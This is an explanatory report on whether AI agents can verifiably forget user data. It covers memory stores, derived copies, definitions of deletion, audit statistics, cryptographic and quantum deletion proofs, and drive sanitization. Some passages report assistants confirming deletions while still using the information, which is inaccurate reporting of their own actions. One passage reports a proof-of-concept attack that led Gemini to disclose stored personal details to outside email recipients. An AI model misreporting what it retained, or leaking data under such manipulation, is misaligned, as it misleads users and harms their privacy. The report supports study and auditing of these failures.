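# Can anyone verify that an AI system has truly forgotten something?

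## Where an AI agent keeps what it is told, and what forgetting could mean

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for a user, often over many separate conversations. To be useful from one week to the next, it has to keep some record of what the user said. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Replika and Grok among the agents that keep such a record unless the user opts out.

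Users sometimes want an agent to forget part of that record, perhaps because they shared something confidential by mistake or because the detail is out of date. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) adds the concern that an agent with access to email and other tools will pass the information on. Assistants accept requests to forget and often confirm that they have done so. Whether anyone can check this depends on where the information went and what the user meant by "forget".

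Chatting with a language model almost never changes the model. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) distinguishes the weights from two other things that people also call memory: the context, which is the text the model reads while it writes an answer, and whatever the application saves for later. When an assistant seems to remember a user, it is reading saved text that the application has added to the context along with the new message. The application keeps this text between sessions in a database outside the model, called the memory store.

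### One door code, ten places

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) follows a single secret through such a system. A user called Alice mentions her new door code, 74200, to her agent. That evening the agent summarizes the day's conversation and also saves the code as a separate fact. The following week it uses the summary to write an entry in Alice's profile. Alice then tells it to forget what she wrote.

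The message is a source record, an input that the agent received and stored. The summary, the fact and the profile entry are derived memories. Alice never typed them, and deleting her message does not delete them. Ameur and colleagues tested language models with invented secrets and found that the models copy them into such notes, often digit for digit. In a commercial assistant with all its features switched on, the code could end up in ten kinds of place.

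The most obvious copy of the code is Alice's message in the chat history, and the reply may repeat it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats it has already separated from the account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for Claude.

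The extracted fact and the summary are kept in the memory store, which does not automatically change when the chat history does. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat can leave a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory does not remove any mentions in old chats. To remove the code, Alice would have to go through the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. In Claude's older memory feature, deleting a conversation also removed its content from the memory, but in the current one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the entries stay until the user deletes them individually.

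To find notes later, the agent turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. It stores the embeddings in a search index, which returns the notes whose embeddings are closest to that of a new question. If Alice asks how a visitor gets into the building, the agent can find the note about the door code even though the words differ. A person can't read an embedding, but Ameur and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered much of the original text from embeddings. An index file can also keep an embedding after the note itself has been deleted.

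A cache is a temporary copy that a system keeps to save time. A language model's KV cache stores intermediate calculations for text the model has already read, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. If Alice's conversation is still open, the code is in this cache. The code may also have shaped everything the agent computed afterwards, including plans for actions it hasn't taken yet. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that deleting the record from the memory store left leakage in the running session exactly as high as it was when nothing was deleted.

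Operators keep logs, which are running records of events, to trace faults and abuse. OpenAI may hold logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Some chats also go into separate collections that are kept much longer. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company keeps it for up to two years. It keeps data that users submit as feedback for five years. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

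A backup is a copy of stored data that the operator makes in case of failure. Last night's backup still holds the code, whatever Alice does today. Google says that deleting data completely from its servers takes around two months, which often includes up to a month for recovering data deleted by accident. It also keeps encrypted backups as further protection.

If Alice had the assistant send the code to her dog walker or save it in a calendar, an outside service now has it too. Deleting Gemini activity does not delete what other Google services saved, and third-party services follow their own policies. Information can also leak by accident or through an attack. In a proof of concept, Jarin and colleagues got Gemini to disclose stored personal details to outside email recipients, with a leakage rate of 31.9%.

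The last place the code could remain is the model's weights, and only if the operator uses the conversation for training. Training changes a very large number of weights at once, so any trace of the code has no separate row or file that someone could delete. Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but the data remain in training runs already under way and in models it has already trained.

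### Three meanings of "forgotten"

Nobody has settled how many of these places a deletion must reach. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, call this the depth of deletion. A company could erase the data from every system, down to the hardware, or just stop its service from using the data. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, does not specify which is required. Sun and colleagues add that many components cannot delete individual items, and that others do so late or only superficially.

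In the narrowest sense, "forgotten" means that the record is gone from storage. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) defines exact source-record deletion as the agent removing the specified record and its text. This does not imply that summaries made from the record are also gone. A stricter definition would require removing every copy, wherever it is kept.

A second meaning is that the system can no longer produce the information. Ohrimenko aims for this by ensuring that the model never again receives a deleted message, or anything written with it in view, as context. The message itself need not physically vanish. Avoiding mention of the information is not enough to meet this standard. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option only reduces later references and leaves the source where it was. When Yao and colleagues told agents to forget a secret,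 the instruction looked effective when tested with one ordinary question, but a set of six probing questions drew the secret out of the same session every time. For trained models, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes suppression, which targets a model's outputs, from removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on its weights.

Under the most demanding, counterfactual meaning of forgetting, the system is as it would have been had it never received the information. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines this precisely for data collectors in general. It compares a world in which a user hands over data and later asks for its deletion with one in which the same user stays silent throughout. Deletion succeeds if the joint probability distribution of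 the collector's memory and its communication with everyone else is the same, or nearly the same, in both worlds.

Yao and colleagues adapt the idea to a running agent. The agent's state after step $t$ is $R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at that step and $F$ is the combined effect of the model and the software around it. The door code $z$ first enters at step $\tau$. Running the same sequence of observations without $z$ to the final step $T$ gives the state $R_T^{-z}$, and a forgetting operation $U$ is exact if $U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}$. The two histories are identical up to step $\tau - 1$, so an operator who kept a checkpoint from before step $\tau$ can restart there and replay the rest without the code. If the model's output involves chance, the two states only have to produce nearly equal distributions of future behaviour.

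For weights, the reference is a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. If $D$ is the training set and $F$ now stands for the part to forget, the altered model should be statistically indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one trained on $D \setminus F$. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this standard, because a model that only refuses to answer can get a perfect score on a test that rewards not answering, yet behave quite differently from a model that never saw the data.

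The door code shows how these meanings come apart.

| What happens | Record gone from storage? | Unable to produce the code? | As if never received? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes Alice's message, but the evening summary still contains 74200 | Yes, for the message | No | No |
| The agent deletes nothing, but a filter blocks the code in every answer | No | Yes, while the filter holds | No |
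| The agent erases every copy of the digits, but still plans to remind Alice to tell the dog walker about the new lock | Yes, for the code | Yes | No |
| Alice gave the code in two messages, and the agent erases the first with everything derived from it | Yes, for the first message | No | Yes, for the first message |

Yao and colleagues saw something similar to the lock reminder in experiments. When they removed a withdrawn preference from the agent's source text, the agent still acted on it in 80% of episodes, because the model's own summary contained a paraphrase of the preference. The agent never printed the words that the test searched for.

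In the case of the two messages, Alice pointed to a message, but she presumably wants the code forgotten. A system can meet the strictest standard for forgetting that message and still give the right digits when she asks, because, as Ameur and colleagues note, the second message independently contains the same information. Some information can survive even if the user never repeats it. Ohrimenko gives the example of a user who says that they live in Paris. Deleting that message and the reply to it leaves later answers from which anyone could work out the city. In another example, the model was given only the five most recent messages. The original statement was no longer among them, but an answer based on it was, and the location carried over from one answer to the next.

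The counterfactual standard also needs a limit, since Alice's words may already have affected other people. The basic definition by Garg and colleagues bars a collector from revealing user data to any outside party, because it could not take the data back. That suits private file storage but rules out a public bulletin board. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) proposes a weaker requirement, deletion-as-control. After erasure, the collector's state and behaviour may depend on Alice's data only through the effects those data have already had on others. If the dog walker wrote back to the assistant quoting the code, that reply could stay. This standard seems more realistic for an agent that sends email, but in that case Alice's code would still be in the system.

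### Who could check, and what they can see

Alice herself sees answers and settings pages. OpenAI tells users that the memory summary omits some of what ChatGPT can draw on, and that the list of sources under an answer may be incomplete. Anthropic, by contrast, promises that the settings page lists everything Claude remembers. Jarin and colleagues estimated that the visible memory of five commercial agents showed, on average, about 20% less personal information than the agents stored. An assistant's own assurance is even weaker evidence. In a test by Ohrimenko, Copilot replied that it would not retain a sensitive fact, and the entry was gone from its saved memories. Copilot then referred to the fact because it was still in the chat history.

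An outside auditor without the company's cooperation sees the same kind of answers as Alice but can ask questions more systematically. Jarin and colleagues invented users with 83 kinds of personal detail, choosing values so unusual that a model was unlikely to know them from elsewhere. They then ran about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. Such a detail is a planted secret, and a test that judges deletion by the system's answers is a behavioural audit. All five agents still disclosed something after deletion. Saleh and colleagues add a control, an otherwise identical agent that never received the secret, to trace a correct answer to the original message and rule out a lucky guess. They could match the two agents because they built the memory system themselves.

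Someone with access to the files can find copies that questioning the system would not reveal. Ameur and colleagues imagine an attacker who has everything the system ever wrote to storage, including backups and the leftover space in databases, and the current encryption keys. This attacker does not have the weights or what was in working memory at the moment of deletion. A forensic examiner with a seized server would have part of the attacker's access.

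A regulator can order a company to produce records and give access to its systems, so it may be able to inspect the files and even the training records. It still needs to know where to look, and sometimes the company does not know either. Clearview AI, for example, built a facial recognition system from billions of images from the internet. According to Sun and colleagues, when people asked the company to erase their photographs, it could not identify all the pictures of a given person because it had never tagged them. Several regulators fined Clearview in 2022.

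The operator has the most access, since it can inspect the answers, files, weights and records of what went into training. It is normally the only party that could retrain a model without Alice's conversation and compare the two. But its own claim is the one being checked, and Garg and colleagues observe that a data collector mostly has nothing to gain from honouring deletion requests. An honest company can use their definition to check whether its procedures work, but Alice cannot use it to prove that her data is gone. They note that such proof is impossible in general, since a dishonest company could always have made a secret copy first. The exceptions they mention need special conditions, such as a known limit on how much the company can store, or data held in quantum form.

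## What a test that finds nothing can prove

An auditor who finds Alice's door code after a deletion has shown that the deletion failed. If the auditor finds nothing, either the code is gone or the search missed it. The strength of an empty result as evidence of deletion depends on how many secrets the auditor looked for and how good the search was.

### Zero out of 35

Ameur and colleagues tested their own storage scheme by planting 35 secrets in an agent's conversations, asking the system to forget them, and then searching everything it had stored. They recovered none. If each deleted secret has the same probability $p$ of being recoverable, independently of the others, the probability that $n$ searches all find nothing is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 20%, all 35 searches would find nothing about four times in 10,000, so the result practically rules that rate out. If $p$ were 2%, this would happen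 about half the time, so the result provides almost no evidence against that rate.

By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced the empty result less than 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the upper limit:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This limit is 8.2% for 35 secrets and 1.5% for 200. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. With more than 30 patients, the limit is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of patients. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted secrets.

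The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate. The true rate in the experiment may well be zero, but 35 secrets are too few to rule out that one in 13 survives. Even with a limit of 1.5%, a company that handles a million deletion requests could fail almost 15,000 times without contradicting the test.

Rare failures are a problem for larger tests too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares how likely a clean result on a 520-trial benchmark is under two failure rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower one. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so it is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

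The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and tests of AI agents often break this assumption by repeating similar tasks. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports a rule that an agent never violated in 456 runs, but the runs came from only 114 tasks. Counting tasks gives an upper limit of 2.6%, while counting runs gives 0.66%, which the paper calls optimistic. The 35 secrets may not be independent either, since Ameur and colleagues built them from four sentence templates and placed them in five long conversations. In the worst case, all the secrets in a conversation survive or disappear together, which leaves only five independent trials and raises the limit to 45%. The correct limit is probably much closer to 8.2%, but nobody can calculate it from the zero result alone.

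Planted secrets also have to resemble what users want forgotten. A typical one in this experiment gave a five-digit door code and the invented name of a building manager, which an auditor can search for exactly. If a user regrets having described a divorce, there is no such string to search for, so the 8.2% does not apply to that case.

The limit applies only to the recovery methods the auditor tried. Ameur and colleagues also tested a simpler scheme that encrypts each record with its own key and destroys the deleted message's key. Searching the raw files for the exact secrets found none of the 35. That result alone would give the same limit of 8.2%. But 22 of the 35 secrets still leaked, in whole or in part, because the agent's notes, which remained readable, repeated them or mentioned their topic.

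Ordinary questions to the agent can also miss traces of a deleted secret. *MemCut* (2026), a benchmark of 456 secrets, compares what an agent recovers through its own memory system with what the same model can work out when given the surviving evidence. Deleting the messages that disclosed a secret reduced recovery through the memory system far more than recovery from the supplied evidence. Even after a language model chose ten more messages to delete, the secret could still be worked out from the surviving evidence in 39–76% of cases.

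### Reading part of a drive

A forensic examiner who doesn't have time to read every byte of a large server can read a random sample instead. Standards for wiping storage media also allow this.

Suppose the examiner reads a random 10% of a drive. If the drive contains one leftover fragment of Alice's data, the examiner has a 10% chance of finding it. If the drive contains ten fragments scattered at random, the chance of missing them all is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the examiner has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the ten fragments lie side by side and the examiner reads the drive in long stretches, that chance falls back towards 10%, because each stretch will usually contain all of them or none. If there is only one fragment, the examiner would have to read 95% of the drive to have a 95% chance of finding it.

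Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, use a formula for such spot checks. If $m$ of a device's $d$ memory blocks contain something they shouldn't and the examiner checks $t$ blocks at random, the probability of finding at least one of them is $1-(1-m/d)^t$. In their example, a wireless sensor has 5,120 blocks, 51 of them are bad, and the examiner checks 512. The formula gives 99.4% (the paper prints 99.94%). If only one block were bad, checking 512 would find it only about 10% of the time. Sampling can therefore show that a drive wasn't properly wiped, but it is likely to miss something as short as five digits.

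### The two controls

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were. In a deletion test, an auditor can answer this question with a positive control, which means running the same search on a system known to retain the information and checking that the search finds it.

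As a control, Ameur and colleagues ran their attack on a store that had only deleted the records in the ordinary way, and the attack recovered all 35 secrets. In a larger experiment, it recovered 70 of 71 after ordinary deletion and none under their own scheme. The zeros are therefore not the result of a broken attack.

The control can also be used to correct the upper limit on how often information survives. If a search finds surviving information only a fraction $s$ of the time, the corrected limit is roughly $p_{\max}/s$. For a search that works half the time, a limit of 8.2% becomes 16.4%. But $s$ depends on the form in which the information survives. After ordinary deletion, all 35 secrets were still in the files as literal text, which is the easiest form to find, so the control result is weaker evidence that the attack would have caught a loose paraphrase.

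Without a positive control, a test can be badly wrong. In one version of their benchmark, Saleh and colleagues asked two language models, Mistral and Phi-3, to put their answers in one field of a structured reply, while the scoring program read a different field. Both models officially scored zero recoveries out of 104, which by the formula above would put the recovery rate below 2.8%. But the raw replies contained the secret in 77 cases for Mistral and 78 for Phi-3.

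When a test does find something, the auditor has to rule out guessing. If Alice's code were 1234, an agent that had never received it might still produce it. As a control, Saleh and colleagues tested matched agents that they had never given the secret. In their main experiment, these agents produced none of 200 secrets, so by the same formula the rate of lucky guesses is at most 1.5%.

An auditor who has no second system can use decoys for a similar purpose. To test whether leftover embeddings revealed a secret, Ameur and colleagues had an attack choose between the true sentence and 99 decoys that differed only in the number and the invented word. Guessing would pick the true sentence 1% of the time. After ordinary deletion, the attack picked it for 26 of the 35 secrets, or 74%.

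### Why copying rules out a general proof

Even with good controls, an auditor learns only about the system they searched. Suppose an employee had copied the agent's notes to a private drive the day before Alice asked for deletion. The attack by Ameur and colleagues would still find nothing, and they explicitly exclude such copies from their guarantee.

No message from the company can prove that it kept no copy of Alice's code. Two companies could run the same software. One deletes the code, while the other copies it to a disconnected machine and then deletes the original in the same way. Afterward, the second company can send exactly the messages that the first would send, including a signed statement and the right answer to any challenge. Copying ordinary data doesn't change the original, so Alice has no way to tell the companies apart.

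Encryption alone does not prove that a recipient has deleted a file. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) contrasts an encrypted message with a locked safe. If the recipient, Bob, returns the safe without ever having had the key, the sender, Alice, knows that he will not be able to open it later. But Bob can delete an encrypted file in front of her, keep a copy, and wait for the key.

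A proof of deletion therefore needs an extra assumption that rules out a secret copy. Cryptographers have found several that work, although none holds for an ordinary cloud service.

### Leaving no room for a copy

Perito and Tsudik designed their method, a proof of secure erasure, for small devices with a fixed amount of memory, such as wireless sensors. If the device has $n$ bits of writable memory, the person checking it sends $n$ freshly generated random bits, which the device stores in place of its old contents and then sends back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns every bit correctly had no space left for anything older. A device that kept a five-digit code would have to guess the random bits that no longer fitted, and would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts.

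Sending everything back uses a lot of battery power, so Perito and Tsudik had the device reply with a checksum, a short number calculated from all the data. An ordinary checksum would be insecure because the device could calculate it as the bits arrived and throw them away. Their checksum also depends on a key, which is the last part of the random data, so the device must store everything else before it can start calculating. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the fastest of three checksums took another 28.

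This works only if the memory is completely full. Calculating the checksum needs between 106 and 124 bytes of working memory. The random data cannot occupy that space, and a door code would easily fit in it. Perito and Tsudik suggest including the contents of the working memory in the checksum, since the person checking can predict them.

The proof holds only if the tester knows exactly how much memory the device has and nobody has altered the hardware. The device must also be cut off from everyone else during the test, or it could send the random data to a helper that stores it and calculates the answer. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that these methods have traditionally relied on such non-standard assumptions about the attacker, and proves a protocol secure against distant attackers. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation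 requirements* (2024) presents three protocols that provably deter the device from outsourcing the work. Protocols of this type time the replies to a series of quick challenges, because answers from a distant helper would arrive too late.

A cloud service meets none of these conditions. Its operator can add storage at any time, outsiders do not know how much it has, and its machines constantly exchange data with others. The method also erases everything on the device, so an operator who used it to honour Alice's request would destroy the data of every other customer on the same machines.

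### Assuming an honest company

Garg and colleagues avoid the secret-copy problem by assuming that the company is honest. Their formal standard, deletion-compliance, is based on the two-world comparison described earlier.

Let $X$ be the company's program, $Y$ the user who asks for deletion, and $Z$ everyone else. The real world $R$ is the one in which $Y$ sends data and then has all of it deleted. In the ideal world $I$, $Y$ sends nothing. A distinguisher $D$ is any procedure that receives the contents of the company's memory and everything the others have seen, and outputs 1 or 0 as its guess about which world it is in. The company is deletion-compliant if, for all efficient programs $Y$ and $Z$ and every $D$,

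$$\left|\Pr[D(\mathit{state}_X^R, \mathit{view}_Z^R)=1]-\Pr[D(\mathit{state}_X^I, \mathit{view}_Z^I)=1]\right| \le \varepsilon(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a security parameter, which works like the length of a cryptographic key, and $\varepsilon$ is an error that shrinks extremely fast as $\lambda$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, deletion is perfect.

Since $D$ receives the whole memory, the standard covers traces that a search for the door code would miss. For example, if a company stores files one after another, the gap left by a deleted file can reveal its size and perhaps its owner. The company can avoid this with a history-independent data structure, whose layout in memory depends only on its present contents. It also needs a secure login system, or another user could read Alice's data and still have it after she deletes it.

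The standard does excuse a company for missing connections it could not have recognized. Suppose it assigns Alice a pseudonym by scrambling her name with a secret key, and she then opens a second account under that pseudonym. If she deletes only the first account, the second still contains her scrambled real name. The company cannot know this, so it does not have to find the scrambled name.

Garg and colleagues also define a weaker version of their standard for companies that pass data on. A small storage firm that rents space from a larger one can meet it by forwarding each deletion request, as long as the larger firm deletes the data properly. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the original standard mixes deletion with privacy. They propose an alternative that drops the privacy requirement, and history-independent data structures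 satisfy it.

A mathematical proof is probably more useful to a company that wants to get deletion right than any number of searches that find nothing, because it covers every possible way of examining the memory. But the proof applies only to a description of the system. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that translating an existing system into their model takes some judgement, and that an engineer could easily leave out details such as metadata or how the system allocates memory. The model also treats the company's program as the only one running on the machine, so the proof covers a separate backup program only if the description includes it.

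Alice would have to trust that the company runs the program it described and has no other copy of the data. Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can help show which program the company ran, but not that nobody copied the data beforehand.

### Data that cannot be copied

Quantum physics removes the problem of hidden copies, because no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam used this fact to design an encryption scheme in which Bob can prove to Alice that he has given up any chance of reading her message.

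Alice prepares a row of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Each qubit carries a random bit, which she writes in one of two ways, called bases. Measuring a qubit in the basis she used reveals the bit. Measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. Alice scrambles her message using the bits in the first basis and keeps the bits in the second basis as checks. The list of bases is part of her secret key.

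To delete the message, Bob measures every qubit in the second basis and sends Alice the results as ordinary bits. She accepts them if they agree with her checks. Bob does not know which qubits are checks, so he cannot measure only those and save the rest. His measurements destroy the bits he would need to unscramble the message, so he cannot read it even if he later gets the key.

The security proof uses a form of the uncertainty principle. For $n$ qubits, and leaving out a small error term,

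$$H_{\min}(X \mid E) + H_{\max}(Z \mid Z') \ge n$$

$X$ is the string Alice would get by measuring all the qubits in the first basis, and $Z$ is the string she would get in the second. $H_{\min}(X \mid E)$ measures how hard it is to guess $X$ from any quantum information $E$ that someone has kept. $H_{\max}(Z \mid Z')$ is the number of bits needed to correct Bob's reported string $Z'$ into $Z$. If Bob's report is almost right, very few bits are needed, so guessing $X$ must be almost as hard as guessing $n$ random bits.

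The original scheme works for one message and requires Alice and Bob to share a secret key. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message to Bob, and includes a version where Alice and Bob exchange only ordinary bits. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) extends it to homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on data without decrypting it.

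*Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer schemes in which even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot recover the message once Alice has accepted the proof. In some, anyone can check the proof, not just Alice. Under standard assumptions, however, schemes that guaranteed security against unlimited computing power needed more qubits per bit of message as the security parameter grew. At a parameter of 128, a 1,000-byte message would take on the order of a million qubits. Chung and colleagues reduced the number of qubits per bit to a constant, which can be close to one for long messages.

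For an AI assistant, the need to read the data is a bigger obstacle than the number of qubits required. Broadbent and Islam point out that the guarantee fails if Bob has the key before he deletes, because he can then read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a valid proof. An assistant has to read Alice's door code to tell it to her visitor, and from then on the code exists as ordinary data. Homomorphic encryption could in principle get around this, but the service would have to run its language model on encrypted quantum data and keep the qubits intact until Alice asked it to forget.

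## How storage media are wiped and checked

AI services keep users' messages on magnetic disks and flash drives, and both can retain data long after a program has deleted it. Engineers can reliably wipe a whole drive before its owner sells, reuses or throws it away. Alice's request is harder to meet because her door code is on a drive that the company will keep using for everyone else.

### What deletion leaves on a magnetic disk

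A file system keeps an index of where each file's contents lie on the drive. Deleting a file usually removes its entry from the index and marks the space as free. The contents stay there until the computer writes something else in the same place, and a recovery program can find them by reading the drive directly.

The owner of a magnetic disk can erase a file's data by overwriting the file before deleting it. Each numbered sector has a fixed place on the disk, so new data sent to that number replace the old magnetic pattern. The main exception is a sector that has become unreliable. The drive replaces it with a spare, so overwriting reaches only the spare, and the old data may remain in the original sector.

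For many years, people worried that a single overwrite was not enough, because an overwritten bit might leave a faint magnetic trace of its earlier value that a laboratory could in principle detect. In 1996 the computer scientist Peter Gutmann described a procedure that overwrites the data 35 times, with varied patterns meant to obscure any trace. Government standards generally specified fewer passes. A US Air Force procedure, for example, fills the drive with zeros, then with ones, then with an arbitrary character, and reads the drive back to confirm that it contains only that character.

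There is little evidence that anyone could recover much data after such treatment. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public demonstration of bulk recovery from a magnetic disk after repeated overwriting. They had worked closely with several government agencies and were well placed to hear of one, but they acknowledged that someone might have done so in secret. Their remark also concerns only bulk recovery, so a laboratory might still be able to recover a few bytes, which is all that a door code takes up.

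### Why flash drives keep old versions

Solid-state drives (SSDs) and USB sticks use flash memory, which cannot overwrite data in place. A flash chip groups its memory into pages, and the pages into blocks. The drive can write a single page, but writing only turns 1s into 0s. To get the 1s back, it has to erase an entire block. Wei and colleagues describe blocks that typically contained 64 to 256 pages, the largest of which held about a megabyte.

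Erasing a megabyte to change one sentence would be slow, so the drive's controller writes the new version to an empty page. It then updates an internal map that links the addresses the computer uses to physical pages. Suppose Alice's code is at address 500 and a program overwrites that address with zeros. The controller writes the zeros to an empty page and links address 500 to it. The old page still holds 74200, but ordinary read commands can't reach it. The code disappears only when the controller erases the whole block, and the user can't control when that happens.

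Drives also contain more memory than their owners can use. The SSDs in the 2011 study had between 6% and 25% more flash than advertised. A drive sold as 1,000 gigabytes would then have an extra 60 to 250 gigabytes where old data could remain without the owner being able to access it.

To see how many old copies of a file accumulate, Wei and colleagues created 1,000 small files on an SSD, took the drive apart and searched the chips. Some files had as many as 16 old copies, which the controller had made while moving data to free up blocks. The equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000 to build. The researchers estimated that a simpler version would cost $200 and require only moderate technical skill.

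### How much survived on 12 drives

Wei and colleagues then tested the usual ways of wiping a drive. They filled each SSD with 88-byte "fingerprints", each containing a serial number and a checksum, and wrote over the drive several times so that the fingerprints would also reach the spare memory. After running an erase command, they dismantled the drive and counted the surviving fingerprints by reading the chips directly, so that they didn't have to rely on what the drive reported.

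Many drives have a built-in command that tells the controller to erase everything. Of the 12 drives, eight reported supporting it. One of these encrypted its contents, so nobody could tell from the chips whether the command had worked. Of the other seven, four erased the data reliably. Two had a bug that usually made them erase only the first address, but they correctly reported a failure. The last reported success, but all its data was still in place and a computer could still open its file system.

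Overwriting the whole drive with ordinary software also gave mixed results. Two passes were enough in most cases, but on one drive about a gigabyte, or roughly 1% of the data, remained after 20 passes. A commercial version of a four-pass US military standard left a single fingerprint on another drive. On some drives, one pass in random order took more than two days.

The researchers also tried degaussing, which uses a strong magnetic field to wipe and disable magnetic disks. Flash does not store data magnetically, but they thought the field might induce electric currents strong enough to damage the chips. They put seven chips through a machine that the US National Security Agency had evaluated for hard drives, and all the data survived.

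In the test closest to Alice's request, Wei and colleagues tried to erase single files while leaving the rest of the drive alone. They filled one-gigabyte files with fingerprints and overwrote them using government and commercial procedures, none of which worked reliably. The worst run on the SSDs left between 4.1% and 75.7% of the file, depending on the procedure. Gutmann's 35 passes left between 0.8% and 4.3% on the SSDs, but 71.7% on a USB drive. Even the best single result on an SSD, 0.01%, left 100 kilobytes, enough space for 20,000 five-digit door codes. These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers tested several procedures on the same drive and a later one could overwrite what an earlier one had missed.

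Some programs instead overwrite all the free space on a drive to remove data left behind by earlier deletions. After 100 rounds of this, between 53% and 87% of the deleted data remained, because the programs could only overwrite free space that had an address, and the pages holding the old data had none.

A controller could wipe old pages individually by turning all their remaining 1s into 0s, which makes them unreadable without erasing the whole block. Wei and colleagues tested this on 16 kinds of chip. It caused no errors in chips that store one bit per cell. In chips with two bits per cell, wiping a page always ruined one other page, so the controller would have to move that page's data first. Repeated wiping damaged further pages on most of these chips. In a simulation, wiping every old version of the data immediately made writes take 6.4 times as long if a block could tolerate 16 wipes,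 and twice as long if it could tolerate 64. An operator would need drives with this feature built into the controller, since ordinary software can't access the pages.

### What has changed since 2011

The percentages describe particular drives from 2011, and today's data centres use newer ones. The erase commands have changed too. In 2011, a command to erase every block containing user data, including blocks the user cannot reach, existed only in a draft specification, and none of the 12 drives supported it. The storage industry now has a detailed standard, IEEE 2883, for wiping each type of drive.

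The spare memory remains a problem. A summary of the current US guidelines by BitRaser, which sells erasure software, includes the example of an SSD on which simple overwriting leaves a significant amount of data unchanged. DriveSavers, a data-recovery company, also reports finding data on magnetic disks and encrypted SSDs that someone had "wiped" by standard procedures, usually because nobody had checked the result. Its account is some evidence that wiping still fails in practice, but it gives no numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how often.

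### Clear, purge and destroy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published its guidelines for wiping media in 2006, as Connolly recounts in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*. The second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard, appeared on 26 September 2025 and replaced a version from 2014.

The guidelines call the process sanitization, which NIST's glossary defines as making access to the chosen data "infeasible for a given level of effort". A drive might therefore be safe from someone with a recovery program but not from someone who can remove its chips. The guidelines describe three methods.

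| Method | What the owner does | Whom it should stop | Can the owner reuse the device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every address that a user can reach, or resets the device to its factory state | Someone using ordinary recovery software | Yes |
| Purge | Uses a technique suited to the medium, such as a block erase, destroying an encryption key, or degaussing a magnetic disk | A well-equipped laboratory | Often, but degaussing may ruin it |
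| Destroy | Burns, melts or otherwise breaks up the device | A well-equipped laboratory | No |

According to BitRaser, the guidelines now advise against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times. They also warn that clearing may leave data exposed on modern magnetic and flash drives. Some phones and office machines offer only a factory reset, which may just delete the pointers to files. That still counts as clearing if nobody can recover the data by ordinary means. Clearing isn't meant to protect against an attacker who reads the chips.

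Earlier versions of the guidelines included detailed instructions for particular devices. NIST has replaced all but the material on encryption keys with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883, specifications from the National Security Agency, or another standard that the organization has approved. Connolly explains that IEEE 2883-2022 specifies the exact commands for clearing and purging each major type of physical storage, from hard drives to memory cards. Its name for the third method is "destruct". A companion document from 2025 adds recommendations but does not change the standard.

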